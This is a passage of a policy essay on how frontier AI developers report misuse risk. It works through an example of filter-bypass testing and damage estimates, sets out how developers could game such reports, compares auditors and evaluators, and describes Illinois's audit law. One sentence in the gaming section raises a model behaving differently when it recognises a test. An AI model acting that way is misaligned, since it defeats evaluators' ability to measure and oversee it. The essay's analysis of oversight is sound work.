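| Limit | £50 million a year |
| Change since the last report | Up from £24 million when recalculated with this year's test (the last report said £9 million) |
| Who checked it | An auditor checked the coverage and a government institute repeated both tests, but nobody checked the number of criminal groups or the damage each would do |

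The £33 million comes from a short calculation. The developer's experts guess that 200 criminal groups will try to use the model. Ten of them (5%) get into the unfiltered product. Of the other 190, about 23 get past the filter, if they succeed as often as the testers did (12%). That makes 33 groups, and the experts guess that the model's help lets each do an extra £1 million of damage.

The range is wide because the experts' guesses run from 50 to 800 groups, and from £0.2 million to £5 million of extra damage per group. Testing only 50 people adds some uncertainty too.

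Each entry makes it harder for the developer to mislead readers with another. If the report left out coverage, for example, the estimate would be 24 groups instead of 33, and readers would not know about the unfiltered product.

The results of each test can also be used to check the other. Suppose the developer put little effort into the test of danger and reported that the model took over only 6 of the 20 networks. The 50 testers work with the same model, so if those who got past the filter used it to take over many networks, the low score would look suspicious.

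The entry for change is the most informative. This year the developer hired better testers and gave them more time, and 6 of 50 got past the filter. When the same testers attacked last year's system, 10 of 50 succeeded, so the filter has improved. The previous report had recorded only 2 successes out of 50. Without recalculating that figure, the filter would have seemed three times worse because the developer tested it properly.

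The risk still went up, because the experts think the new model doubles the damage each successful group can do. Readers of a press release about the filter alone could have learned that 40% fewer attackers get through without learning that the risk went up.

The limit works like the pairs that Campos and colleagues propose. At the present level of danger, up to 10 of the 50 testers could get past the filter without pushing the estimate above £50 million. If the next model doubled the damage per group again, no more than 3 could. The developer can work this out before training that model, which gives it time to strengthen the filter or close the gap in coverage.

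### What the developer could still game

The £50 million limit applies to the central estimate, but the top of the range is £290 million. If only the central estimate counts, the developer has little reason to narrow the range with better data. A cautious regulator would apply the limit to the top of the range, and this developer would exceed it.

The figure of 200 criminal groups is the easiest to manipulate, because no test can check it and the developer could pick experts who tend to give low estimates. An outside body could give every developer the same estimate, much as all countries use the same factors to convert greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. The estimate might still be wrong, but developers couldn't choose it to suit themselves, and their reports would be easier to compare.

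The developer could also improve the test result by widening the filter until it blocked harmless requests. Also reporting the share of harmless requests refused would expose this. It is harder to guard against testers who are less skilled than real criminals, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The developer might also leave out a threat altogether. A regulator can prevent this with a list of threats that every report must cover, but the list will have gaps. For example, the new Illinois law covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A report would not have to cover a wave of ransom attacks costing £1 million each.

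### Auditors, evaluators and government institutes

Checking whether a filter is on requires different skills from checking whether a test was hard enough:

| Who checks | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors | Whether safeguards exist, where they are on, and whether the company follows its own rules | The company chooses and pays them |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR | Whether the tests were demanding and the argument about risk holds up | They depend on the company for access |
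| Government institutes, such as the UK's AISI | Tests that need secret knowledge, and comparisons between companies | They answer to governments, which may want their own AI industry to succeed |

Companies tend to judge themselves kindly, and outside auditing is an established remedy. Campos and colleagues point out that US rules require listed companies to have an outside auditor for their accounts, and warn that without independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for checking compliance because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. It leaves the quality of a framework to a separate kind of review. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews.

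Independent evaluators can examine a report's substance more closely, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing with its conclusion. But an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

A government institute doesn't depend on the company for money. AISI also tested rival companies' models on the same scenarios, which showed differences that would probably not have appeared in separate company reports. But AISI's own July test affected outsiders, so the organizations that check AI companies also need oversight.

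It is probably best for auditors to check the safeguard and its coverage, and for evaluators or institutes to repeat the tests and examine the estimate of risk. Someone other than the developer should choose these checkers. Under the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC secretariat picks each review team, and the same team can't review a country twice in a row. AI companies' systems are complicated enough that changing the team every time would waste much of what it had learned, so changing it every few years may work better.

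### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

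From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The auditor has to report on:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency
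- any material departures from them, and the reasons
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- how it carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models, and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

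These audits mainly cover actions. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as checks of compliance and of the internal controls that support it. In the ransom example, the auditor would confirm that the filter was on where the framework required it and that the company had run the tests it promised. The auditor would not have to judge whether 50 testers were enough or whether £50 million a year was an acceptable limit, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

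The audit also covers the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to report that a company had called a risk "very low" based on a weak test. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which will protect most optimistic estimates.

The law also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, which could make the next auditor reluctant to criticize the developer.

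### Cost, secrecy and timing

The computer industry trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The criticism is fair, but few firms will train auditors for audits that nobody is required to buy. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in 2026 and gave auditors until 2028 to prepare.

A related complaint is that developers already have too much to report. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's agency for digital technology, lists several standards that would help, including fewer overlapping requirements and a global norm that developers regularly report on how they carry out their frameworks. A common table would serve both aims, because a developer could fill it in once for several regulators. Illinois already lets developers meet its transparency requirements with a model card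 they were publishing anyway, and the state can accept compliance with federal rules that are at least roughly as strict. The revenue threshold also spares small companies the expense of an audit.

Companies have a stronger case when they say that full reports would reveal trade secrets. Illinois lets them redact what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They can also make auditors read sensitive documents on the premises without taking notes. Similarly, the Paris Agreement's rules let reviewers see confidential information but not publish it.

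Secrecy matters even more when a report could help an attacker. Criminals would learn from the coverage entry in the example to pose as a security firm. The developer should say publicly only that the filter doesn't cover every product, and tell the auditor which one it misses. Once the developer has closed the gap, it can publish the details, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. Readers still lose some information, as they did when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

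Standards can also be set too early. A hacking test that is hard today may be too easy in a year, and a law that required it would force developers to keep reporting a useless score. Reporting rules can be slow to change. Under the Paris Agreement, C2ES notes, countries will have prepared three rounds of reports by the 2028 deadline for reviewing the rules.

A regulator can avoid much of this by specifying which entries the table must contain and letting developers choose the tests. Developers could then replace a test that had become too easy, as long as they also ran the new one on the previous model. Illinois allows for some change, since developers must review their frameworks every year, and from 2029 a state agency must report annually on any changes the law needs. If regulators wait for better tests, a developer that starts reporting in 2030 will have no earlier results to compare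 with.
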